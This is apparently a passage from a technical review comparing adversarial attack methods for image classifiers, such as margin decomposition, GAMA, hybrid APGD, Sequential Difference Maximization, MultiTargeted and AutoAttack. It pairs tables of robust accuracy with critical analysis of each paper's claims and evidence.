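| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 37.54% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral | 61.50% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 37.03% |
| Sensible | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.87% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.51% |

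The loss accounts for only part of the 28-point drop on Adversarial Interpolation. Margin decomposition starts with a step size of 16/255, while the PGD attack that Ma and colleagues ran on cross-entropy used 0.8/255 throughout. Their tests show that a large first step helps. Two other experiments isolate the loss better. In the first, 20 steps of PGD at a fixed step size succeeded more often on z(m) alone than on the full margin for all four unusual defences, but not for standard adversarial training. In the second, they used the two-stage loss in SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, without changing the number of queries. On 1,000 images, the success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adversarial Interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on Feature Scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sensible.

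The last column of the table also shows how much a staged run can miss. On Adversarial Interpolation, targeting the wrong classes one by one lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points.

Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as one cause of the imbalance. A network trained with it learns to give the wrong classes some probability, spread evenly among them. This flattens the gradients of the wrong logits, so the correct logit dominates. Three of the four unusual defences use label smoothing. To test the idea, they trained the same kind of network with and without smoothing, and found that smoothing made the networks harder for PGD to attack without making them more robust. For an ordinary network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, while accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at 0%. For an adversarially trained network, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, while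 accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

### GAMA

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, change the loss gradually. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA, maximises

p(m) − p(y) + λ × [the sum over all classes i of (p(i) − p₀(i))²]

where p₀(i) is the probability of class i before the attack. Antoniou and colleagues describe the squared term as a difference between logits, but both the equation and the algorithm that Sriramanan and colleagues print apply it to probabilities. The first two terms are the probability margin loss that Xie and colleagues studied four years later.

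The schedule for CIFAR-10, again with 100 steps, is as follows.

1. Shift every pixel by the full budget, up or down at random.
2. Set λ to 50 and lower it by 2 at each step, so that it reaches zero after 25 steps.
3. For the remaining 75 steps, climb the probability margin alone.
4. Use a step size of twice the budget, and divide it by ten at step 60 and again at step 85.

The gradient of the squared term is 2λ times the sum of (p(i) − p₀(i)) ∇p(i), so each class gets a weight proportional to how far its probability has moved. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. With λ at 50, a class whose probability has changed by 0.01 gets a weight of 1, the same as each class in the margin. In the printed algorithm, p₀ comes from the noisy starting point, so the squared term has no effect on the first step. Because that step can move a pixel across the whole allowed range, probabilities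 will often change by much more than 0.01, and the squared term can then dominate until λ becomes small.

Sriramanan and colleagues took the idea from graduated optimisation, which first maximises a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually restores the original. As evidence of smoothing, they plot the loss around an image for a network trained on single-step attacks. The surface is bumpy with the margin loss alone and smoother when the squared term is added at λ = 25.

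On ten CIFAR-10 defences, one 100-step run of GAMA left lower accuracy than five restarts of either APGD on DLR or FAB, the component of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change. In a separate test of GAMA's components on a TRADES network, PGD left 55.61% accuracy with cross-entropy, 54.19% with the logit margin and 53.94% with the probability margin. Adding the squared term to the probability margin lowered accuracy to 53.73%, and the full attack lowered it to 53.29%. Sriramanan and colleagues credit the fading weight and the starting noise with improving the attack, but these figures don't separate the two. When they used only ten steps and kept the weight λ constant, the squared term did not help: accuracy was 54.96% with it and 54.87% without it. Its benefit therefore seems to depend on enough steps, a changing weight or both.

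### Alternating objectives

Margin decomposition and GAMA each combine a staged loss with a particular theory and step-size schedule. Antoniou and colleagues removed both to test the effect of switching losses alone. They ran PGD from the original image for 100 steps, with a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget, and divided the run into equal stages. A two-stage attack runs 50 steps on each of two losses, and a three-stage attack runs about 33 on each of cross-entropy, the margin and DLR.

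The tests covered 25 models from RobustBench: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Among single losses, the margin left the lowest accuracy on 22 models and cross-entropy on two, and they tied on one. Cross-entropy followed by either the margin or DLR beat both of its component losses on all 25. On the CIFAR-10 models, switching from cross-entropy to the margin lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better of the two losses did alone. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR gave an average gain of 1.39 points by the same measure. The gain with DLR was larger because DLR alone was weaker than the margin, and the two staged attacks ended within 0.04 points of each other. The gain from switching to the margin was about 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet.

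Antoniou and colleagues also compared switching with two other ways to combine cross-entropy and the margin. The first maximizes a weighted sum of the two losses throughout the attack. The second runs each loss separately for 50 steps from the original image and counts the attack as successful if either run works. The table gives averages of the accuracies they report for the 15 CIFAR-10 models.

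| Attack (100 steps in total) | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.47% |
| DLR | 57.40% |
| Margin | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of cross-entropy and margin, two settings | 57.09% and 56.87% |
| Margin, then DLR | 56.94% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 56.25% |
| Margin, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Cross-entropy and margin in separate 50-step runs | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80% |
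| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 55.76% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin, then DLR | 55.76% |

The weighted sums did about as well as the margin alone, one slightly better and the other slightly worse. A sum has only one gradient at each point, so it can stall like any other single loss. The separate runs did much better, even though each loss had only half the steps, which is direct evidence that the two losses fail on different images. These runs lowered accuracy by 0.77 of the 1.05 points gained by switching. The other 0.28 points come from letting the margin start where cross-entropy stopped. Most of the gain is therefore evidence for using several losses, and the rest is evidence for using them in sequence within one run.

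Switching from the margin to DLR had almost no effect. Antoniou and colleagues think this is because the two formulas are similar, and suggest that switching helps only when the losses are different enough. They also measured the distance between successive points of the search, using three models. When the attack used one loss throughout, the steps became shorter and the search settled into a small region. Switching losses caused a sudden jump. This confirms that the search starts moving again, but doesn't by itself show that the new region contains more adversarial examples.

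Finally, they compared their three-stage attack with GAMA and margin decomposition on the CIFAR-10 models, using the same step-size schedule for both attacks in each comparison. Average accuracy under their attack was 55.63%, against 55.76% for GAMA, and 55.61%, against 55.73% for margin decomposition. These leads amount to 12 or 13 images in a test set of 10,000, and one model accounted for more than half of the lead over GAMA. The 0.15-point average lead they report over margin decomposition covers only the 13 models where their attack won. A single run of margin decomposition tries only one of its two terms, but with five restarts the lead was still about 0.10 points.

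### Hybrid APGD

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) applied the idea to APGD, the optimiser used in AutoAttack, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. They divide APGD into an initialisation phase and a main loop of 100 steps, and give each phase its own loss. Variant A uses cross-entropy for the initialisation and DLR for the main loop, and variant B does the reverse. The running time stays about the same. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 model.

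| Attack | Initialisation | Main loop | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 70.28% |
| Variant B | DLR | cross-entropy | 69.55% |
| APGD on DLR | DLR | DLR | 68.23% |
| Variant A | cross-entropy | DLR | 67.67% |
| Variant A+ | cross-entropy, then a few extra steps | DLR | 67.44% |
| Targeted APGD | targeted DLR | targeted DLR, repeated for several classes | 67.29% |

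Variant A beat APGD on DLR on all 12 models tested, by 0.6 points on average. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy suits the initialisation and DLR the main loop. Their table supports the choice of DLR for the main loop better than the choice of cross-entropy for the initialisation. Variant B is weak because it spends 100 steps on cross-entropy, so it should be compared with APGD on cross-entropy, which it beat by 0.73 points. Over the eight models on which they ran every variant, starting with the other loss improved the cross-entropy loop by 0.72 points and the DLR loop by 0.64. Opening with a different loss from the one in the main loop therefore helped in both cases, and cross-entropy has no clear advantage as the opening loss.

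These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe the initialisation as a single pass that averages the gradient over several evaluations, in case the model has random components. For a model without them, this amounts to one gradient at the starting point, which determines only the direction of the first step. But APGD's first step is twice the size of the budget, so it moves nearly every pixel to one edge of its allowed range, and that gradient determines which edge.

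The way APGD stores its best result may add a second effect. The version in torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, stores the highest loss so far along with its point and gradient. The first gradient it stores is the one computed at the start of the attack. At eight checkpoints, the first after 22 steps, the code checks whether the loss has improved enough. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the stored point.

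In variant A, the first stored value would be a cross-entropy, which is always positive. DLR is never above zero while the model classifies the input correctly, so no later point could replace the stored value until the attack succeeded. At least once every two checkpoints, the run would return to its starting point and restart along the stored cross-entropy gradient with a smaller step, making it a series of short searches from the same point. This is an inference from the code, and it holds only if Al-Najjar and Jelasity left the stored value unchanged when they switched the loss. They do write that they kept the rest of APGD unchanged.

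The same mechanism cannot explain variant B's gain, because the stored value there would be a DLR of at most zero, which the first cross-entropy value would immediately replace. This gain must come from the direction of the first step, unless the initialisation does more than the description suggests. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not report a test that resets the stored value after the first gradient, which would show how much of variant A's gain comes from the repeated returns.

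Variant A+ has a clearer first stage. Before the DLR steps, it takes a few steps that maximise

[z(y) − z(t)] / [z(first) − ½(z(third) + z(fourth))]

where t is the class with the tenth-highest logit, chosen again at each step, and "first", "third" and "fourth" refer to the ranking of the logits. The attack compares the chosen classes between successive steps and moves on to DLR after the first large jump in the share that stay the same. Al-Najjar and Jelasity explain these steps as a push away from class t. The formula has another effect, which may matter more. For a correctly classified image, its gradient lowers the correct logit as well as the tenth, raises the third and fourth, and gives no weight to the leading wrong class. The extra steps therefore bring in the third-ranked class, which DLR would push down, and the fourth, to which DLR gives no weight. They lowered accuracy by a further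 0.2 points on average and brought the attack within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 of the 12 models.

### Which loss should come first

All four methods finish with a loss that compares the correct class with its strongest rival, using logits, probabilities or DLR. The reverse order did worse where researchers tried it. On Adversarial Interpolation, margin decomposition succeeded on 45.18% of the images. Leaving out the full-margin stage reduced this to 44.53%, and putting the full margin first reduced it to 43.17%. Antoniou and colleagues found that starting with cross-entropy left lower accuracy than the reverse order on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.40 points when the other loss was the margin and 0.49 when it was DLR. In GAMA, Sriramanan and colleagues only reduce the weight of the squared term, so they did not test the reverse order.

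On all 15 models, the separate 50-step runs did worse than cross-entropy followed by the margin, but better than the margin followed by cross-entropy. The margin therefore works better when it starts from the end point of the cross-entropy stage than from the original image, while cross-entropy works worse when it starts from the end point of the margin stage. A likely reason is that the margin pushes towards whichever wrong class is leading at the time, and the early leader may be the wrong rival, as it was in the synthetic example. Cross-entropy raises all the wrong classes, so the choice of rival comes later, when the image is closer to the boundaries. GAMA's squared term and the extra steps of variant A+ also involve several classes early on. Margin decomposition fits this account less well, because its z(m) stage pushes towards the leading wrong class from the first step, and z(m) was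 the better of the two terms on the unusual defences.

The researchers give other explanations. Al-Najjar and Jelasity write that cross-entropy provides strong initial gradients. Under an infinity-norm budget, which applies to nine of their 12 models, APGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's strength makes no difference and any advantage must come from its direction. Antoniou and colleagues credit the switch itself. They suggest that switching may also have produced the gains that Sriramanan and colleagues attribute to smoothing and that Ma and colleagues attribute to balanced gradients. They argue against the imbalance theory because cross-entropy, the margin and DLR all combine several logits and should all suffer from imbalance, yet alternating between them works at least as well as margin decomposition.

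That argument has a gap, because none of their 15 CIFAR-10 models is among the six that Ma and colleagues found susceptible to imbalance. On models with fairly balanced gradients, both theories predict that the two attacks will perform about equally. The predictions differ for a model such as Adversarial Interpolation. If switching alone is enough, cross-entropy followed by the margin should reduce its accuracy to about 45%, as margin decomposition did. If imbalance is the cause, accuracy should stay much higher, because Ma and colleagues found that on such models attacking with cross-entropy gave nearly the same results as attacking with −z(y) alone.

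## Sequential Difference Maximization, a multi-stage attack from 2025 and 2026

The attacks described so far switch between two or three losses in a run. Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) uses five, and repeats the sequence in longer runs. Liu and colleagues published it in September 2025 and presented an expanded version at ICML 2026. They observed that a cross-entropy attack can reach a high loss on an image that the model still classifies correctly. Instead of aiming to lower the correct class's probability, they therefore chose to maximise the probability margin, p(m) − p(y), as Xie and colleagues had done in 2024. SDM works towards this goal in stages rather than optimising the margin directly.

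### Cycles, stages and steps

A run has C cycles, each cycle has N stages, and each stage has T gradient steps, for a total of C × N × T steps. The steps are ordinary signed PGD steps with a fixed step size, and only the loss changes.

1. Start from the unaltered image, with no random noise.
2. In stage 1, take T steps that maximise −p(y).
3. In stage n, for n from 2 to N, take T steps that maximise the n-th version of a new loss, the Directional Probability Difference Ratio (DPDR).
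4. Begin each stage at the point where the last one ended.
5. After stage N, return to stage 1 from the current point and begin the next cycle.

All the recommended settings use five stages per cycle. A 10-step run has one cycle with two steps per stage, a 100-step run has two cycles with ten steps per stage, and a 500-step run has four cycles with 25 steps per stage.

Liu and colleagues write that each stage passes its optimal solution to the next, but their printed algorithm passes each stage's last point and returns the last point of the run. An implementation that follows it literally could find an adversarial example in one cycle and lose it in the next, when stage 1 again lowers only p(y).

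### What the DPDR loss does

Write q(n) for the n-th largest probability among all the classes, including the correct one. The loss for stage n is

DPDR(n) = [p(m) − p(y)] / (φ − s × [p(m) − q(n) − φ] + ζ)

where s is the sign of the numerator, −1 while the model is right and +1 once it is wrong. The constant ζ is 10⁻¹⁰ and prevents division by zero. The term φ is half the maximum of p(m) − q(n), and its purpose is to keep the denominator positive.

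While the attack is still failing, s is −1 and the denominator becomes

φ + [p(m) − q(n) − φ] + ζ = p(m) − q(n) + ζ

so φ cancels. The 2025 version gives this result. The 2026 version prints p(m) − q(n) − φ instead, which does not follow from its own equation and can't be right, because in stage 2 it would be zero or negative while the text requires a positive number.

**Stage 2.** For a correctly classified image, the largest probability is p(y) and the second largest is p(m). So q(2) = p(m), the denominator is just ζ, and

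DPDR(2) = 10¹⁰ × [p(m) − p(y)]

The constant has no effect on signed steps, so stage 2 should take the same steps as PGD on the probability margin. Liu and colleagues describe stage 2 as pushing down the second-largest probability, but until the attack succeeds, it needs to raise that probability. The formula works only because that term drops out.

**Stage 3.** With k for the third-placed class, the loss is now

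DPDR(3) = [p(m) − p(y)] / [p(m) − p(k)]

if we neglect ζ. DLR written in probabilities would have p(y) − p(k) in the denominator. The two look different, but if r is the value of DPDR(3), the DLR version equals r / (1 − r). For negative r this rises whenever r rises, so both losses have the same gradient direction. Until the attack succeeds, stage 3 is therefore DLR with probabilities in place of logits. The substitution costs DLR its main advantage, since multiplying all the logits by a constant does change ratios of differences between probabilities.

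**Later stages.** For any stage from the third on, the gradient while the attack is failing is a positive multiple of

p(m) [p(y) − q(n)] ∇z(m) − p(y) [p(m) − q(n)] ∇z(y) − q(n) [p(y) − p(m)] ∇z(n)

where z(n) is the logit of the n-th-placed class. Only three logits appear. If the n-th class has almost no probability, the last term vanishes and the other two get nearly equal weights, which gives the direction of the logit margin. The loss itself shows the same thing. With q(n) at zero it equals 1 − p(y)/p(m), or 1 − exp[z(y) − z(m)], and this depends on nothing but the logit margin.

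### A 10-step run

Suppose a ten-class model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct class, 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04 to the next four, and 0.006 to each of the other five. The table shows how strongly each stage would push each logit from this point, scaled so that the push on the correct class is always −1. In a real run the probabilities change from step to step, but the table holds them fixed so that the stages can be compared.

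| Steps | Loss | Correct | Leading wrong | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −p(y) | −1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| 3–4 | DPDR(2) | −1 | +0.92 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 5–6 | DPDR(3) | −1 | +1.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 | DPDR(4) | −1 | +1.09 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 9–10 | DPDR(5) | −1 | +1.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

Steps 1 and 2 are in effect cross-entropy steps, which raise every wrong class. With the usual step size of 2/255 and budget of 8/255, they can change a pixel by half the budget. Steps 3 and 4 concentrate on the leading wrong class and can use the other half. Steps 5 and 6 begin to push a rival class down, and the last four steps are close to steps on the logit margin.

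Liu and colleagues say that the later stages compress the probabilities of irrelevant classes one after another so that the probability of the leading wrong class can rise. This compression occurs in this example, but it is small after stage 3. In effect, SDM applies the main losses from earlier papers in sequence, first cross-entropy, then the probability margin, then a form of DLR, and finally something close to the logit margin.

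If the image crosses the boundary during the run, s changes to +1 and the denominator becomes 2φ − [p(m) − q(n)] + ζ. Raising the loss still raises p(m) and lowers p(y), so the attack keeps widening the model's error. Neither version of the paper specifies what the maximum inside φ ranges over. It is probably the batch of images, in which case the steps on an image that already fools the model may depend on the other images in its batch.

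Pushing adversarial images past the decision boundary can help them keep fooling the model after they are altered. In 2026 Liu and colleagues flipped their adversarial images, shifted them by four pixels and added two kinds of noise. SDM's images kept the highest success rate in every case.

### A possible rounding problem in stage 2

The result for stage 2 holds in exact arithmetic, but software that differentiates the formula as printed may get a different result because ζ is so small. For the leading wrong class, the numerator contributes 1/ζ, or 10¹⁰, to the gradient. The denominator contributes two terms that should cancel, one through p(m) and one through q(2). Each has size [p(y) − p(m)] / ζ², which is 10¹⁹ when the gap between the two probabilities is 0.1.

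Numbers in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic have about seven significant digits, so adding 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁹ leaves 10¹⁹ unchanged. If the software does this addition before the two large terms cancel, the gradient loses its term for the leading wrong class, leaving only the gradient of −p(y). Stage 2 would then repeat stage 1, except on images where the two probabilities are already within about 0.003 of each other.

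This is an inference from the formula, and the published code may avoid the problem, but one tuning experiment fits it well. Liu and colleagues divided 10-step runs into either two stages of five steps or five stages of two steps, and tested both settings on eight CIFAR models. The average success rate was 63.8% with two stages and 67.2% with five. On the same models, 500 steps of PGD on cross-entropy averaged 64.4%, and the attack they label C&W averaged 67.2%. On the four models trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, the two-stage setting came within 0.25 points of PGD, while C&W was about four to six points higher.

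If the second stage had increased the probability margin, it should have found some of the errors that C&W found. Five steps may have been too few, although each loss had only two steps in the better setting. Repeating the two-stage run in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about sixteen digits, would take little compute and show whether limited numerical precision was the cause.

### Does the argument for stages hold?

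Liu and colleagues justify the stages with a short proof. Maximising p(m) − p(y) involves two goals, lowering p(y) and raising p(m). They compute how the whole set of probabilities changes when the correct logit falls and when the leading wrong logit rises. The cosine of the angle between these two changes is always strictly between 0 and 1, so the goals are partly correlated. In the example above, the cosine is 0.73. They conclude that this correlation makes optimisation much harder and that maximising the difference directly tends to end in a local optimum.

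The proof is fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A positive inner product means that a change which serves one goal also serves the other to some extent, which if anything should make it easier to pursue them together. The calculation also considers changes to one logit at a time, whereas an attacker changes pixels, each of which affects all the logits. Whether gradient steps get stuck depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the pixels, which the proof doesn't cover. The argument for margin decomposition is at least based on gradients at the pixels, which Ma and colleagues compared.

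An experiment could support the claim where the proof does not. Neither version reports the obvious one, which is to run the probability margin for all 500 steps and compare it with SDM under the same step size. The 2025 version also asserts, without a test, that the margin and DLR are prone to local optima. Neither version reports a run with the stages in a different order, although Al-Najjar and Jelasity included such a reversal in a much shorter paper.

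Better evidence comes from a baseline that Xie and colleagues compared with PMA. Under plain PGD with 100 steps, the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues left lower accuracy than the probability margin on 28 of 29 models, by 0.54 points on average. That attack uses different losses from SDM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing one objective into parts, but it shows that a sequence of older losses can work better than directly maximising the probability margin, which is SDM's objective.

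The exact timing of the switch between stages may matter little. Xie and colleagues varied the length of PMA's first stage from 15 to 30 steps out of 100, and robust accuracy changed by at most 0.07 points on each of six models.

### Success rates

The main comparison in the 2026 version uses eight models for each dataset, combining two network designs with four training methods. Each attack had 500 steps in total, with budgets of 8/255 in the infinity-norm and 1.0 in the 2-norm. The table gives averages over the eight models. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

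| Dataset and norm | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm | 50.3% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100, infinity-norm | 72.8% | 76.0% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, infinity-norm | 74.4% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 59.7% | 50.7% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 2-norm | 75.5% | 71.3% | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 2-norm | 70.0% | 53.7% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

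SDM had the highest success rate on all 24 models under both norms. The paper's discussion focuses on its lead over PGD and APGD, which is four to five points in the infinity-norm. Its lead over C&W, the strongest of the three rivals in that norm, is only 1.6 to 2.3 points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which loss the baseline uses. In the 2-norm, SDM leads APGD by about four to six points.

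Reproducing the 2-norm results requires consulting the code, because the printed procedure scales the gradient to length 1 and then takes its sign, which undoes the scaling. With the stated step size of 0.2, a single step on a CIFAR image would have a length of about 11, which is eleven times the budget.

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues tested six ready-made models with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, twice the usual budget for this dataset. SDM again had the highest success rate of the single attacks on all six, but its average lead over APGD was only 1.2 percentage points. Because AutoAttack requires so much computation, they ran it on only one model, a transformer called Swin-L. AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% of images there, compared with 70.31% for SDM and 68.05% for APGD.

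The comparison with AutoAttack on CIFAR differs between the two versions. In the 2025 version, SDM with 1,000 steps produced 0.2 to 0.7 points more errors than AutoAttack on four CIFAR-10 defences (TRADES, MART, HAT and LOAT) in the infinity-norm. In the 2026 version, with 500 steps and a different network, SDM was slightly ahead on standard adversarial training but 0.3 to 0.7 points behind on MART, HAT and LOAT, for both CIFAR datasets. Over the eight models in this later test, it averaged 0.25 points less than AutoAttack. When Liu and colleagues replaced the APGD parts of AutoAttack with SDM, the new ensemble beat the original by 0.41 points and SDM alone by about 0.65. So SDM comes close to AutoAttack, but the other attacks in the ensemble still find errors that it misses.

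The 2025 version also used SDM to generate examples for adversarial training. When 10-step SDM replaced PGD, the five defences' error rates were about two points lower on average, on both clean and attacked images.

### Tuning, large budgets and missing comparisons

The main limitation Liu and colleagues name is that they have no theory for choosing how many cycles, stages and steps to use. They warn that new architectures or datasets may need their own settings. They chose their recommended settings by trying combinations on eight CIFAR models, which are also among the 24 models in the main comparison. The baselines had no comparable tuning.

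This is poor practice, but it probably explains little of SDM's lead. The choice matters at 10 steps, where the two candidate settings differ by an average of 3.4 points in the published table (the text gives 4.54). At 20 steps the best and worst settings are only 0.19 points apart, and at 50 steps the differences are a few hundredths of a point, too small to account for a lead of several points at 500 steps.

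Every combination in the published tuning tables had at least five stages, except the two-stage setting at 10 steps, so the results can't show whether stages 4 and 5 add anything to stage 3. Their gradients are close to the logit margin's, so a plain margin stage might work just as well, and it wouldn't require sorting probabilities.

SDM was ahead at the budgets that evaluators normally use, but its advantage disappears at large budgets. Liu and colleagues tested six budgets in each norm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using models from standard adversarial training. They write that SDM performs best at every budget, but in their table APGD is ahead in 12 of the 24 cases. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, for example, APGD succeeds on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. APGD's leads are at most 0.53 percentage points, and they occur where every attack succeeds on nearly every image. One possible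 reason for them is that APGD had ten restarts, whereas SDM always begins from the original image and may keep returning to the same region.

A more serious weakness is that none of the main baselines is another staged attack of the kind discussed above. The 2026 version cites neither margin decomposition nor PMA, and its opening claim that gradient-based attacks have hardly advanced since APGD leaves out six years of such work. No independent replication of SDM seems to have appeared by December 2026, so all of these figures come from one research group.

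PMA would be the most useful addition. Its single-run version uses the same two losses that the formulas give for SDM's first two stages. Running both attacks with the same models, number of steps and step-size schedule would show how much SDM's three remaining stages contribute.

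## The view that several objectives should be run and the worst result kept

Staged attacks such as SDM search only once per image, and that search can miss an adversarial example. Evaluators who distrust any single search run several attacks with different objectives and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. The usual argument for this starts from the fact that the ranking of the losses changes between models. After testing 25 models, Antoniou and colleagues concluded that no surrogate loss is reliable enough on its own. In tests by Xie and colleagues, PGD on the margin loss left accuracy 7.8 points lower than PGD on cross-entropy for one ImageNet model, but 0.2 points higher for two others.

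Their probability margin loss beat the older losses on all 29 models, which weakens the argument that different models need different losses. But the loss that does best on a model overall can still fail on images where a weaker loss would succeed, so the case for running several objectives depends more on differences between images than on differences between models.

### Taking the worst case for each image

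Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues that evaluators should combine attacks image by image, counting an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it. Papers often report a model's error rate under each attack separately and judge the model by the highest. Suppose a test set has two images, and one attack succeeds only on the first and another only on the second. The model's error rate is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who tries both fools it on every image. With n images and n attacks that each succeed only on a different image, the highest single-attack rate is 1/n and the combined rate is 100%.

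For a model without random components, the combined result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The less the attacks' successes overlap, the more combining them tightens that bound. If two attacks leave robust accuracies of 50% and 52%, the combined figure could be anywhere from 2% to 50%.

The rule assumes the attacker can try many attacks before committing to one. Goodfellow concedes that a real attacker may lack the time, or may lose access after suspicious attempts, though anyone with a copy of the model can test the attacks in private. He also points out that random restarts follow the same rule, but vary the starting point instead of the objective.

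### MultiTargeted and its guarantee

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, vary the objective in a systematic way. Their attack, MultiTargeted, makes a separate run for each wrong class t and maximises

z(t) − z(y)

MultiTargeted keeps t fixed for the whole run, whereas the margin loss uses whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, even if it isn't t.

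In the two-pixel example, the run for class 2 moves towards (0.60, 0.60) and succeeds from every starting point. The run for class 3 always ends at (0.60, 0.40) and fails, but this doesn't affect the final result because the successful class 2 run is kept. The margin and cross-entropy attacks both fail from some starting points.

The logits in that example are linear, and Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation for such models. The proof also requires the allowed region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual budgets meet this condition.

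1. If every logit is a linear function of the pixels, so is z(t) − z(y). Its gradient is the same everywhere, and a linear function on a convex region has no local peak below its highest value. Gradient steps therefore reach the maximum from any start, given enough of them.
2. An adversarial example exists exactly when z(t) − z(y) is positive somewhere in the region for at least one wrong class t.
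3. With K classes, K − 1 runs check every wrong class, so one of them must find an adversarial example if there is one.

The margin attack has no such guarantee, even on a linear model. Its loss is the highest of several linear functions, so it is bowl-shaped and can have separate peaks at different edges of the allowed region. Cross-entropy is bowl-shaped too. In Gowal and colleagues' simplest example, the input is a single number and only one end of its allowed range fools the model. The margin attack reaches that end from half of the starting points, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time, while two runs of MultiTargeted always succeed.

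They then generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. When an adversarial example existed, two restarts of ordinary PGD found one 96.16% of the time. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable but 92.39% when only one was. A better classifier leaves fewer wrong classes reachable, so the disadvantage of ordinary PGD should grow as models improve.

The guarantee holds for a deep network only if its logits are linear throughout the allowed region. It also requires a run for every wrong class, which means 999 runs on ImageNet. Evaluators usually target only the few highest-scoring wrong classes, so they could leave a reachable class untargeted even when the model is linear.

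Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with a version of PGD whose optimiser, step size and loss they had tuned for each network. Both attacks used the same number of gradient evaluations. The combined attack in the table below adds a margin run to each round of targeted runs, which increases computation by about 11%.

| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined attack | Worst case over all three |
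|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

In 2019 the paper's abstract credited MultiTargeted with first place on a public leaderboard for the digit network, for reducing accuracy to 88.36%. The table shows that this figure came from the combined attack. MultiTargeted alone reached 88.43%, just short of the previous record of 88.42%, and tuned PGD beat both by using 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps. The digit result is therefore evidence for using many restarts rather than for MultiTargeted. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted beat tuned PGD by about half a percentage point on each network.

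Linearity probably explains the difference. Gowal and colleagues compared the logits' gradients at a hundred random points around test images, and found that the CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear there while the digit network was not. A later comparison by Croce and Hein fits this explanation. They ran APGD on DLR with either five untargeted restarts or nine targets. The targeted version reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, with a gap of up to 12.5 points. The untargeted version did better on six of nine digit models, although it took fewer steps.

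A stronger attack can also change which defence looks best. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust to ordinary PGD than the same network without them, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack varies the search method as well as the objective. The last column of the table gives, for each part, the largest gap in robust accuracy across 49 models between that part and the most successful part on the same model.

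| Part | What it optimises | Runs per image | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Raises cross-entropy within the budget | One, of 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD on targeted DLR | Raises the target's logit relative to the correct one, on a scale set by the other logits | Nine targets, 100 steps each | 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Shrinks the change needed to cross the boundary with the target class | Nine targets, 100 steps each | 59 points |
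| Square Attack | Raises the margin by random search, without gradients | One, of 5,000 queries | 89 points |

(Croce and Hein give 70 points for Square Attack, but a model in their appendix kept 88.55% accuracy under it and 0.01% under targeted DLR.)

Targeted DLR divides z(t) − z(y), where t is the target class, by the highest logit minus the average of the third and fourth highest, the same denominator as in the extra steps of variant A+. The ordinary DLR denominator would not work here because, if the correct class ranked first and the target third, the numerator and denominator would be equal in size and opposite in sign, and the loss would be stuck at −1.

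FAB has no perturbation budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and looks for the nearest point on it. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses only the model's output scores, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

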